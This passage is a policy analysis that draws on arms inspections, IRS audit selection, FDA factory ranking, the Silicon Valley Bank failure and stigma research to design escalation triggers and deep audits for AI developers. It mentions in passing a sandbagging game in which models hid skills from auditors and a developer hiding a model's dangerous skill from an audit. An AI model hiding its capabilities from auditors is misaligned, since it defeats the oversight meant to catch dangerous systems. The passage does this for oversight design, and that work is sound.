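Inspectors go beyond routine visits when they can do so without accusing anyone. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections and 140 complementary accesses between July 2021 and June 2022, or about one access for every 16 inspections. Complementary accesses are short-notice visits allowed under the Additional Protocol. Some are only selective checks, so a visit doesn't mark the host as a suspect.

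New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, let each side make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without giving a reason. An inspector might choose one missile at a base and count its warheads, while covers hid their design. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections in all. A quota like this makes asking for an inspection less awkward, since unused inspections expire at the end of the year.

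New START's inspection quota didn't keep inspections going when relations between the United States and Russia broke down. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with inspections still suspended. Most inspections were also limited to sites that the other side had listed, so a quota of this type wouldn't have uncovered Iraq's secret buildings. An AI regulator that relied on random deep audits of registered models would likewise miss models that a developer never registered.

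### Why inspectors so rarely escalate

Softer methods often made a special inspection unnecessary. Heinonen says the IAEA could have used one in South Korea and Libya but didn't need to, because both governments gave it access to the sites, people and documents it asked for. That explains those two cases well, but not why the agency still didn't use a special inspection in Syria, where softer methods had plainly failed by 2011.

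The threat of an inspection can also deter violations without an inspection ever taking place. It may have deterred many of the states that never cheated, but nobody knows how many of them would have cheated otherwise. It failed to deter others. Libya and Syria both pursued secret nuclear work after the Board had reaffirmed special inspections in 1992, and Syria used chemical weapons while it belonged to a treaty with challenge inspections. Heinonen concludes that some states didn't think the risk of detection was high enough to stop them.

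Fear of refusal is harder to separate from the political harm of accusing a state, since both are greatest when the state is hostile. The IAEA had good reason to fear refusal after North Korea responded to its request by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An IAEA chief considering a request to Syria would have known that a refusal could show the agency to be powerless. But states have no right to refuse a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and nobody has requested one. Inspectors have also made hundreds of intrusive visits under rules that don't require an accusation. This suggests that the need to accuse a state is a bigger obstacle than fear of refusal in ordinary times.

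The comparison is imperfect. A complementary access is smaller and cheaper than a special inspection, and the United States and Russia each accepted visits under New START so that they could make their own. A state that suspects a violation may also stay silent because it would have to reveal its intelligence sources, or because it fears that inspectors will find nothing and so clear a guilty party. Governments seldom publish their reasons, and there are very few cases to study, with one special inspection carried out, one refused and no challenge inspections requested. In the case of Iran since 2025, the accusation is already public, and war and refusal are enough to explain why inspectors still lack access.

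Heinonen suggests that the threshold for a special inspection "may have become too high as a result of its non-use". He was arguing for his former agency to use these inspections, but the idea is plausible. After thirty years without one, the next request will look like an emergency even if it concerns a minor question.

Much of the debate about AI audits concerns who should approve escalation and how fast. The chemical weapons treaty makes challenge inspections unusually easy to approve, but this has never mattered because no state has ever requested one. An AI scheme can avoid some of this problem by making escalation compulsory when a published trigger is met, so that the auditor reports a number without accusing anyone. It could also require a few deep audits every year, so that the first one doesn't happen during a scandal. Compulsory triggers would still miss vague suspicions that fit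 no rule, and someone would have to be willing to request an audit in those cases.

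## How tax, drug and bank regulators choose whom to inspect closely

Arms inspectors have used their deeper powers too rarely for anyone to measure how well those powers work. Tax, drug and bank regulators routinely choose targets for closer inspection, so their records give better evidence of what should trigger one. In the United States, the IRS scores tax returns, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ranks drug factories, and the Federal Reserve groups banks by size and grades them.

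### From a letter to a meeting

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the overall IRS audit rate at 0.54 percent, based on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), budget cuts halved the audit rate between 2010 and 2016. The IRS lost 15 percent of the examiners who do audits by letter and a larger share of those with more specialised skills. A regulator short of money can therefore lose much of its capacity for deep inspections while still doing routine ones.

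The IRS settles the simplest problems without an audit. It corrects arithmetic errors, compares returns with what third parties report, and sends some taxpayers a "soft notice" asking them to fix a possible mistake. About 70 percent of audits are done by letter and cover only a few items. The rest involve a meeting with an examiner, in person or online. At the 2014 audit rate, roughly one return in 600 leads to a meeting. Criminal penalties are rare.

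A return doesn't have to go through these steps in order. The kind of problem largely determines the kind of audit, because an examiner can check receipts for a business expense by post but can't easily find unreported income that way.

A taxpayer who doesn't answer a letter audit in time generally loses the disputed claim. Elzayn and colleagues note that poorer households may struggle to understand the letter or collect the documents. Letter audits may therefore count some unanswered letters as errors, which would make the audits look more accurate than they are. A rule that escalates an AI audit when a developer withholds its logs is safer, because withholding them leads to closer inspection rather than an automatic finding against the developer.

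### Why the IRS audits some people at random

A tax authority learns whether a return was wrong only by auditing it. If it always audited restaurants and never florists, it would collect plenty of evidence of cheating by restaurants and none about florists. If it then chose whom to audit using a score based on its past audits, it would keep choosing restaurants. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

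Through its National Research Program, the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line. These research audits take so much work that they made up only about 2 percent of audits for tax year 2014. They cover the whole return, so they can find kinds of error that the ordinary rules don't cover. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of IRS audit selection, reports that the current risk scores rely mainly on data from these audits. In some audit programmes, examiners then read the top-ranked returns and choose the items most worth checking.

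The same study, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), used simulations to compare ways of choosing whom to audit. A model that predicted how much unpaid tax an audit would find did significantly better than a simpler one that predicted only whether it would find more than $200. Training the first model on ordinary audits as well as random ones increased the tax detected over the simulation by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million. But ordinary audits reflect the habits of whoever chose them, and adding them without careful correction could make existing biases worse, according to the study.

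The simulation used a simplified stand-in for the real scoring system because the IRS keeps the details secret to stop taxpayers from adjusting their returns to avoid selection. AI developers could similarly adjust their behavior to avoid a published trigger. The IRS did let Elzayn and colleagues study its data and some of its selection methods, provided they disclosed nothing that would help people avoid an audit. An AI regulator could likewise publish what its trigger is meant to catch, keep the exact thresholds confidential, and let outside researchers test whether the trigger works and whom it selects.

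### How a race-blind score picked out Black taxpayers

Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They put the audit rates at 1.2 to 1.7 percent for Black taxpayers and about 0.4 percent for everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They checked their assumptions by matching some taxpayers to records of self-reported race.

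Much of the racial gap in audit rates comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Black claimants were still audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

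The main cause seems to be the target the IRS set for its model. The agency's largest programme for auditing claimants aims to detect wrongly claimed credits and ignores other unpaid tax. The claimants who owe the most are often people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately not Black, and only part of what they owe counts as a wrongly claimed credit. Returns from Black claimants more often seemed to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim, and those mistakes affect the credit directly. When the researchers simulated a model that targeted all unpaid tax, it selected Black claimants less often than others.

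A sensible-looking target, such as a high hit rate, can steer an agency away from the audits that recover the most money. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 audits of claims for children find 80 errors averaging $2,000, and 100 audits of business income find 40 errors averaging $15,000. An agency seeking a high hit rate will choose the first group and recover $160,000 instead of $600,000. The real equivalent of this target is a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without changing the tax owed. In the 2023 version of their paper, Elzayn and colleagues found that designing the audit-selection model to minimise this rate tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers.

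The data may have added to the problem. Black claimants overclaimed credits more often, but not by enough to explain the full gap in audits. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the model's inputs, such as proxies for who has custody of a child, may predict errors better for some groups than for others. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, because they couldn't examine the actual model in detail.

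They also tested a remedy in which the IRS audits the same number of claimants but looks for all unpaid tax. A smaller share of the people audited would be Black, and the IRS would find more unpaid tax. But each audit would cost more, because business income takes longer to check than a child's address.

The IRS has acknowledged the disparity and promised to re-evaluate the methods that caused it, according to an opinion piece that Brown Watch republished. Elzayn and colleagues found similar results across 2010 to 2018, so their estimates can't show whether later changes have helped. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes newer IRS models that pick out high-income people, large partnerships and hedge funds. Those models are designed to find larger sums, but they don't by themselves fix how the IRS selects people who claim the credit.

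### Ranking drug factories

A tax score predicts what an audit would find. The FDA's model for choosing which drug factories to inspect also accounts for how much harm a fault could do.

Until 2012, US law set a two-year cycle for inspecting drug factories, according to *A Guide to FDA's 'Risk-Based' Site Selection Model for CGMP Surveillance Inspections* by the consultancy The FDA Group. The FDA had begun to prioritize inspections by risk in 2005, and a 2012 law replaced the fixed cycle with that approach. Wan explains in *CDER Site Selection Model* that the FDA now scores each site to decide the order of its routine inspections. The score depends on the site's compliance history, the type of facility, the inherent risk of its products, the time since its last inspection, signs of a hazard and how many people its drugs reach.

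Some of these factors measure the stakes and others depend on findings, so the FDA combines two approaches that most published AI audit designs keep separate. RAPS's *FDA issues revised site selection model* reports that product risk, for example, is higher for sterile drugs and for drugs whose helpful dose is close to a harmful one. A factory that makes such drugs ranks higher even if it has a clean record.

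Time since the last inspection raises every site's score until inspectors visit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tablet factory starts at 20 points and an injection factory at 40, each gains 5 points a year, and inspectors visit at 50. They will inspect the injection factory every two years and the tablet factory every six. If a complaint adds 15 points to the tablet factory's score, they will visit it after three years. Even a site that shows no warning signs eventually gets an inspection, which an AI trigger based only on test scores would not guarantee.

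The model ranks sites for routine surveillance only. A for-cause inspection follows a specific suspicion, such as a report of contaminated medicine, so it doesn't need to wait for the site's turn. Comparing how often the two kinds of inspection find violations would be a poor way to judge the ranking, because for-cause inspections begin with evidence of a problem. For the same reason, an AI regulator should report the results of triggered, random and tip-based audits separately.

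A work group reviews the FDA's model every year, and a steering committee approves changes. In 2023 the FDA added a factor for countries with a history of violations, according to *FDA now also assesses Countries and Regions as a Risk Factor*. This helps the FDA assess a new factory that has no record of its own, but it also raises the score of a careful factory if others in its country have broken the rules. The factor could also reinforce itself, because more inspections in a country find more violations there. None of the model's six factors is random, so the ranking has nothing like the IRS's randomly selected research audits to correct such a loop.

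### Warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners read a bank's risk models and internal reports as part of their routine work, so they seldom need to seek access. They find it harder to decide how firmly to act on what they read.

The Federal Reserve groups the banks it supervises mainly by assets, with dividing lines at $10 billion and $100 billion and a separate group for the banks that matter most to the world's financial system. Larger banks face stricter rules and have bigger teams of examiners. Examiners also examine single subjects, such as liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it), and compare several banks at once in "horizontal reviews". They grade each bank and order it to fix problems through formal findings, called matters requiring attention or, if urgent, matters requiring immediate attention. If the bank doesn't improve, they can lower its grade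 or draw up an enforcement agreement.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it put much of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

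The Federal Reserve's own review, from April 2023, includes a long list of warnings:

| When | Warning | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | The bank breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk, on and off | Rated its handling of this risk satisfactory |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Six findings, but liquidity ratings stayed satisfactory |
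| May 2022 | Risk management "not effective" | Three findings |
| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
| August 2022 | Weaknesses across the bank | First downgrade since 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest rate risk | One finding and a plan for another downgrade |
| February 2023 | A staff briefing named the bank as an example of significant risk | Enforcement agreement still in draft |

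The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months on an enforcement agreement but never delivered it.

Some of the routine measures were wrong for this bank. A standard ratio counted its large uninsured accounts as stable deposits, but customers emptied those accounts. The bank also made its own tests easier to pass. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach of its interest rate limits by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money, and it later adopted milder assumptions for its stress tests. Auditors who rely on a developer's own evaluations need to know when the developer changes them.

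But supervisors had enough evidence to act, and the 2023 review attributes much of the delay to how they made decisions. Regional Reserve Banks had the authority to change a bank's rating, but in practice they sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Enforcement against a bank of this size needed Board staff approval. Supervisors had also come to believe that their superiors wanted more proof before any criticism, though no written policy required it. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on the bank's technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

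The bank's move to a stricter tier made matters worse. Supervision hours had fallen by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew. In 2021, a new team of about 20 people replaced one of about 8, but it inherited a satisfactory rating and hesitated to contradict it so soon. Several of the stricter rules had long transition periods, and the bank's first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

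Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned another review from the consultancy Starling. She announced its first findings in September, as reported in NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. It also found that some supervisors thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who could decide.

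The 2023 review concluded that looser rules and a less assertive approach, which followed a 2018 law, impeded supervision, but Starling found that the law had not caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Starling had ties to Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened the rules. Another objection, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, was that Bowman herself had voted for the deregulation. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, notes that Starling's first report mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews.

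They also seem to disagree about the findings. Bowman said in October that supervisors issued 54 findings from 2019 until the bank failed and that none addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Yet the 2023 review lists findings on liquidity and on models of interest rate risk. Both accounts could be right if Bowman means that the findings criticised how the bank managed and modelled its risks without requiring it to reduce them. In that case, the bank could have fixed every finding and still kept the investments that ruined it.

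Starling's second interim review is less critical of the staff. It found that they had taken substantial action that did not solve the problems, and it blamed the division of authority between the Board and the Reserve Banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. All of these reviews cite unclear authority as an explanation, so it is the safest lesson to draw.

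### Changes to bank supervision since 2025

The Federal Reserve told its examiners in late 2025 to concentrate on financial risks that could seriously damage a bank and to spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Under the new principles, findings must state clearly what is wrong and what would count as fixing it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*. Horizontal reviews go ahead only if their benefits outweigh their costs. If a bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating and confirms that the bank has fixed a problem, examiners should normally accept that and close the finding.

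The first change addresses the complaint about the 54 findings. The rule on internal audit is riskier. At Silicon Valley Bank, the draft enforcement agreement covered the internal audit programme, and satisfactory ratings lasted for years after supervisors noticed weaknesses. A safeguard that depends on an up-to-date rating would have worked badly there.

Bowman also moved to cut the Federal Reserve's regulatory staff by about 30 percent. Her predecessor Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, said this would make supervisors slower to respond (The Independent, *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight*, 2025). Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several unnamed people who said some examiners lost their assignments after banks complained to Bowman. If that is true, the remaining examiners would learn the same caution that Starling criticised.

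In 2026 the reforms began to address who makes supervisory decisions. Examiners can now raise concerns directly with senior supervisors in monthly reports. In October, Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take responsibility for supervision, which is now divided along the boundaries of the 12 Reserve Banks' districts. She said that committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. The law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader notes in *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) that the practical effect will depend on how escalation and decision-making change.

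Other reforms reduce routine scrutiny. In September 2026, regulators raised the size limit for banks that can qualify for an examination every 18 months from $3 billion to $6 billion, as a new law required. The Federal Reserve also plans to raise its size thresholds every five years in line with inflation and growth. That makes sense for a bank that grows only as fast as the economy, but Silicon Valley Bank reached the stricter tier at least three years later because the Federal Reserve had doubled the threshold in 2018.

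Outstanding findings fell in the first half of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve report covered in PYMNTS's *Fed's Outstanding Supervisory Findings Fall as Banks Remain 'Sound and Resilient'*. The new principles came out later, so they can't explain the fall. *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (Starling Insights, 2026) reports that Bowman later told Congress many past findings concerned procedures or documents. The fall could mean that banks had become healthier, that examiners had stopped recording trivial problems, or that examiners were missing more real ones. As in the example of the 200 audits, we can't tell from the count alone which of these happened.

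### The three regulators compared

| | IRS | FDA | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the trigger | Confidential scores and rules, which random audits help to calibrate | Six risk factors, including product risk and time since the last visit | Size, ratings, stress tests and earlier findings |
| Who signs off | Models rank returns, and examiners choose the issues in some programmes | The model orders routine visits, and a committee approves changes to it | Reserve Banks for ratings, with Board staff in practice; Board staff for enforcement against large banks |
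| How many cases escalate | 0.54% of returns for 2014; about 30% of audits go beyond letters | Sites in order of score | Every bank that reaches a size threshold; others at the supervisors' discretion |
| What counts as finding something | A change in the tax owed | A breach of manufacturing standards | A formal finding, which may concern only procedures |

The last row shows why one regulator's hit rate can't serve as a target for another. A tax audit that corrects a $300 mistake and a bank examination that uncovers an imminent collapse each count as one success. Even within one agency, a higher hit rate may only mean that examiners have moved to easier cases.

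### Triggers for an industry with little history

Elzayn and colleagues could draw on nearly 72,000 random audits. Six AI developers each releasing four major models a year would take 3,000 years to release that many models. An AI regulator therefore can't train a risk score on past violations as the IRS does, and presenting a score as that precise would mislead people. The FDA's approach is more realistic, since experts can choose a few factors and weights, use them for every company and revise them once a year. The factors might include how capable a model is, what it can do without human approval, how much its training has changed, its record of incidents and the time since its last deep audit.

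Random deep audits would still help find what the experts left out, provided they cover the whole company, as the research audits cover the whole tax return. An audit of a randomly chosen developer that checks only the usual dangerous skills would miss the same things as the routine tier.

The racial disparity in tax audits has a parallel in AI. A wrongly claimed child is easier to detect than hidden business income. Similarly, a developer that logs and shares every incident will look worse than one that keeps poor records. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents through a pilot that four companies joined voluntarily. If the regulator's score only counted incidents, it would send auditors back to those companies and away from others. The score should instead depend on how serious the incidents were, and it should rise when a company's logs have gaps.

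A regulator should also not judge its auditors by how often they find something. Missing documents are easy to find, and an auditor under pressure to show results could fill a report with such findings. Weighting each finding by the harm it could lead to would discourage this, though for new risks the weights are a matter of judgment.

The bank's failure is most relevant to what happens after a deep audit. Its supervisors already had access, evidence and legal power, but nobody had to decide by a particular date. An AI scheme could require each serious finding to include the risk, the official responsible, a deadline and the consequence if the developer misses it, such as a halt to the model's internal use. Seven months of drafting would be far too slow for a company that releases a major model every three months.

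Automatic consequences would also punish developers for auditors' mistakes. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the team with fine-tuning access still wrongly accused two of the three harmless models. A halt should therefore be automatic only when auditors can demonstrate a problem, such as a dangerous skill that a model displays after brief fine-tuning. A suspicion that the model was hiding the skill should go to the authorizer, with a short deadline.

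Developers can also outgrow their tier faster than banks do, because one successful training run may move a company from the middle of the field to the front. A regulator could then disregard any earlier rating and begin deep audits immediately. This would be expensive for a small company that had never faced such an audit, but the regulator could pay for the first one.

Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. The banks in Mint's account had to complain to a regulator to get rid of a strict examiner. An AI developer that hires its own auditor can decline to renew the contract, so the authorizer should have to approve any change of auditor while a serious finding is unresolved.

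## Studies of the stigma that escalation brings

A deep audit that finds nothing can still hurt a developer, because some customers and investors who hear that auditors asked for a closer look will assume the auditors had a good reason. Nobody has measured this for AI, but economists have studied similar reactions to bank loans, fraud investigations and tax audits.

### What an escalation should tell an outsider

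Bayes' rule gives the amount of suspicion that an escalation justifies. The odds of a problem after an escalation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier escalation is for a model with a problem than for a clean one. In the example of the 200 audits, 10 models have a real problem and 190 don't, so the initial odds are 1 to 19. The trigger fires for 80 percent of problem models and 10 percent of clean ones, so escalation is eight times as likely for a problem model. The new odds are 8 to 19, which is a probability of about 30 percent.

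News of an escalation raises the chance of a problem from 5 to 30 percent, so a cautious customer might reasonably wait before buying. But about seven in ten escalated developers have no problem. People who hear that the tests catch 80 percent of problems can easily conclude, wrongly, that 80 percent of escalated models have one.

A clean deep audit should lower suspicion again, by an amount that depends on how good the audit is. An audit that never wrongly accuses a developer must catch 87.5 percent of real problems to bring a cleared developer's chance of having a problem back to 5 percent. If it catches only half, that chance is still 17 percent. Some of the suspicion that remains after a clean result would then be justified, and a press release wouldn't remove it.

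### What banks paid to avoid the discount window

The discount window is the Federal Reserve's traditional way of lending to sound banks that run short of cash. Banks avoid it because outsiders may take a loan as a sign of trouble. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began to offer similar loans through an auction every two weeks, in which all winners paid the lowest accepted bid. Banks that lost the auction could still borrow from the window, so a bank risked nothing by bidding less than the window's interest rate, but if it bid more it could end up paying extra for nearly the same loan.

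Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, examined the bids of 185 banks in 21 auctions. Banks bid above the discount window's rate 56 percent of the time, by an average of 0.44 percentage points, which rose to 1.43 points just after Lehman Brothers failed. On a 28-day loan of $100 million, an extra 0.44 points costs about $34,000. Half of the banks that ever bid above the window's rate did so in at least two thirds of their auctions, so occasional mistakes don't explain the pattern.

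The Federal Reserve didn't publish borrowers' names at the time, but newspapers reported some loans within days, and weekly totals for each Federal Reserve district gave analysts clues. Banks in the New York district, where a borrower was hidden among the most others, were about 20 percent less likely to bid above the discount window's rate. A developer facing a deeper audit would be much easier to identify in an industry with six frontier developers.

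The method infers banks' motives from the price they paid. It gives only a lower limit on what they would pay, since some might have paid more. Unlike banks deciding whether to borrow, developers don't choose to set off a trigger for deeper access, so the results apply best to what developers do control, such as whether to invite auditors in or fight a request.

In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) found the same avoidance in overnight loans between banks from 2014 to 2024. In the year after the 2023 bank failures, small American banks took more than half of these loans at rates above the window's. Hal Scott objects that banks may pay more for reasons other than stigma. One possible reason is that the window requires collateral and these loans don't. But during the 2023 turmoil, banks that paid extra could, on average, have borrowed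 76 percent of the money from the window against collateral they had already placed there.

This second study also compared banks' failure rates. Over the ten years, 0.7 percent of all banks failed, compared with 0.4 percent of those that used the window and 2.4 percent of those that paid extra to avoid it. The window's main programme admits only sound banks, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, outsiders had more reason to worry about banks that paid extra to avoid the window than about banks that borrowed from it. If AI developers behave similarly, a developer that goes to great expense to avoid deep access should worry people more than one that accepts it.

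### Investigations that end without charges

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, keeps its formal investigations private under a rule described in a PLI legal guide. For years, companies weren't sure whether they had to tell shareholders about these investigations. Some did and some didn't, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Solomon and Soltes (2021) obtained confidential records of the SEC's fraud investigations for *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*. An earlier version of their paper covered 618 investigations of 587 listed companies between 2002 and 2005, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC Investigating Your Company For Fraud?*. Only 25 percent of these led to enforcement, close to the 30 percent of escalations that turn up a real problem in the 200-audit example.

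Even when the SEC brought no charges, companies that disclosed an investigation did 11.7 percent worse on the stock market over the next year than those that stayed silent. Companies that disclosed also faced more shareholder lawsuits, and their chief executives were more likely to leave.

These companies decided for themselves whether to disclose. Some may have disclosed because they expected a leak or knew worse news was coming, in which case part of the gap would have appeared anyway. The data are also more than twenty years old and concern accounting fraud, which investors understand better than AI safety.

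There is less evidence on drug factories. *FDA Warning Letter leads to 90% Loss of Sales for Swiss Company* cites Swiss media reports that Similasan lost 90 percent of its US sales after the FDA sent it a warning letter in September 2023. This is one case, and the letter came after inspectors had recorded violations, so it is better evidence of the harm from a finding than of the harm from a suspicion. Industry lawyers, who represent the companies that receive such letters, have asked the FDA to reconsider when it sends them because of the "collateral damage", according to Citeline's *US FDA Urged To Rethink Warning Letters To Avoid ‘Collateral Damage’*. One of their worries is that the agency overlooks late responses. AI audits could easily address this worry by letting the developer explain an odd result before anyone outside hears of it.

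### What passing an audit does to the audited

A false alarm may also change how the developer behaves afterwards. Gemmell and Ratto's *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits* (2012) compared British taxpayers who had been audited at random with others who hadn't. Taxpayers who failed the audit complied more in later years, and those who passed complied less. In a seminar summary published by ZEW, a German research institute, Gemmell added that for some taxpayers the change was clearest once they knew the result.

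Gemmell and Ratto argue that taxpayers learn about audits by going through one. Someone who passes may conclude that another audit is unlikely, and someone who cheated and still passed has learned that auditors can miss things. An AI developer could learn the same lessons. A developer that hid a model's dangerous skill from a deep audit would have particularly good reason to try again.

The effect may not be general. Cleared taxpayers in a similar Norwegian programme showed no change in behaviour. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (2021) points out that random research audits may also teach people little about their real chance of an audit, because taxpayers know they were picked by chance. It studied ordinary Italian audits instead. Most studies have looked at face-to-face audits, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), although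 the IRS did about 85 percent of its audits by letter by 2023. It would still be sensible for an AI scheme to keep cleared developers in the random draw, since this does little harm if the effect does not exist.

### How stigma changes what people do

Suppose that an escalation cost a clean developer 11.7 percent of its value, the figure from the SEC cases. A developer worth $10 billion would lose $1.17 billion from one false alarm, more than a thousand times the low estimate of $1 million for a deep audit. The 11.7 percent figure probably overstates the effect, but even a hundredth of that loss would exceed the price of the audit. Developers may therefore resist disclosure of a deep audit more than the audit itself.

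A regulator choosing a threshold for escalation shouldn't count the developer's whole loss from stigma as harm to society. Competitors may gain the customers that the developer loses, and a share price that fell for no good reason can recover. But the developer will respond to its own loss by contesting requests, explaining away odd results and offering informal access on the condition that nobody calls it an escalation.

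Auditors also have reasons to hesitate, because they know that most escalated developers are clean and that a false alarm could cost a client far more than the audit fee. But waiting for stronger proof makes the stigma worse. Suppose that auditors escalate only 4 of the 10 problem models and 2 of the 190 clean ones. An escalated model now has a 67 percent chance of a problem, so outsiders are right to react more strongly, and the next auditor will be even more reluctant to escalate. The number of problem models that pass also rises from 2 to 6. Something like this may have happened to the IAEA's special inspections, which became harder to request the longer nobody requested one.

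A vague trigger for deeper access suits both sides in the short run. The developer can argue that a strange result doesn't qualify, and the auditor can let it go without breaking a rule. But when somebody does escalate under a vague rule, outsiders will assume that the evidence was strong. A numerical trigger that everyone knows is easily set off does less damage to the developer's reputation.

### Hiding triggered audits among random ones

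Random deep audits can reduce the stigma as well as deter violations. If outsiders learn of each deep audit but not what prompted it, the random ones dilute the suspicion:

| Which models get a deep audit | Deep audits per 200 models | Chance that an audited model has a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered cases only | 27 | 30% |
| Triggered cases and 10% of the rest | 44 | 19% |
| Triggered cases and 50% of the rest | 114 | 8% |
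| All models | 200 | 5% |

A modest lottery removes less than half of the extra suspicion, and removing nearly all of it costs almost as much as auditing everyone. Outsiders can still guess why an audit happened if triggered audits last longer than random ones, or if routine scores are public and show a thirteen-point drop. A public draw would prove that the regulator keeps its promise to audit, but it would also reveal that every audit outside the draw was triggered. The regulator could instead seal the results of each draw and open them a year later.

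Laboratory experiments on the discount window suggest that the timing of borrowing also affects stigma. Participants played banks and investors. Banks short of cash could borrow from the window or from a more expensive source, and investors, who sometimes learned which banks had used the window, decided whether to fund them. Armantier and Holt (2020), in *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma*, found that making the window cheaper or its use harder to detect didn't reduce stigma, but forcing banks to borrow from it at random times did. Armantier and Holt (2023), in *Discount Window Stigma with Random Borrowing*, found that random borrowing still reduced stigma after shocks to the financial system.

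Curing an existing stigma was harder than preventing one. Armantier and Holt (2024), in *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, ran three experiments with 72 participants each. The rules encouraged stigma for 15 rounds, and a remedy applied for the next 15. With random borrowing as the remedy, no more than half of the banks used the discount window in the last three rounds, compared with over 75 percent when the same rule had applied from the start. Doubling the frequency of random borrowing helped but didn't cure the stigma. Even when the window was free, so that avoiding it made no financial sense, fewer than 70 percent of banks used it.

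These participants earned about $26 each, so the experiments don't capture career, press or legal consequences. They still give regulators a reason to start random deep audits before the first triggered one. In the later journal version, Armantier and Holt report that adding a new lending facility can help once the old one is stigmatized.

The auction facility was designed to avoid stigma. Banks came to it in groups, and a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, so a loan did not single out any one bank. Deep audits could also cover companies in groups. METR's pilot in early 2026 examined four companies at once, and nobody could tell from the list of participants which of them, if any, had caused concern.

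### Secrecy and the public's interest in knowing

Scheduled deep reviews of every developer carry no stigma because everyone gets one. Reviewing 24 major models a year this way would cost at least $24 million, compared with about $3 million for triggered audits alone. Reviewing each developer once a year would cost about $6 million, but an extra review between the scheduled ones would still look like an accusation.

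Confidential escalation harms developers less, but developers can defeat the confidentiality. If they may announce that they weren't escalated, the 173 developers in the example that passed will do so, and the other 27 will be identifiable by their silence. A confidentiality rule would therefore have to stop developers from announcing that they passed. Solomon and Soltes also dislike leaving the choice to companies. According to Institutional Investor, they would either require every company to disclose or state clearly that silence brings no legal penalty.

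Secrecy also lets insiders trade on what they know. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020) notes that a federal court ruled in 2016 that companies had no duty to reveal an SEC investigation, so managers and their lawyers may know about one long before shareholders do. The data cover every formal SEC investigation that closed between 2000 and 2017, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, concludes that insiders kept quiet and exploited the information for personal gain. It calls for regulators to watch trading during investigations and for clearer rules on when a company must disclose one. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, so a secret deep audit of either would raise the same problem. Banning trading by executives who know of the audit would help, though a sudden ban might tip people off.

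Publishing the results afterwards would repair some of the harm to clean developers. If the regulator announces only the 8 deep audits that found a problem, people will assume that escalation means guilt. If it also announces the 19 that didn't, they can see that most escalations are false alarms. Each notice should state what the auditors tested and what access they had, because a clean result from a weak audit deserves less trust.

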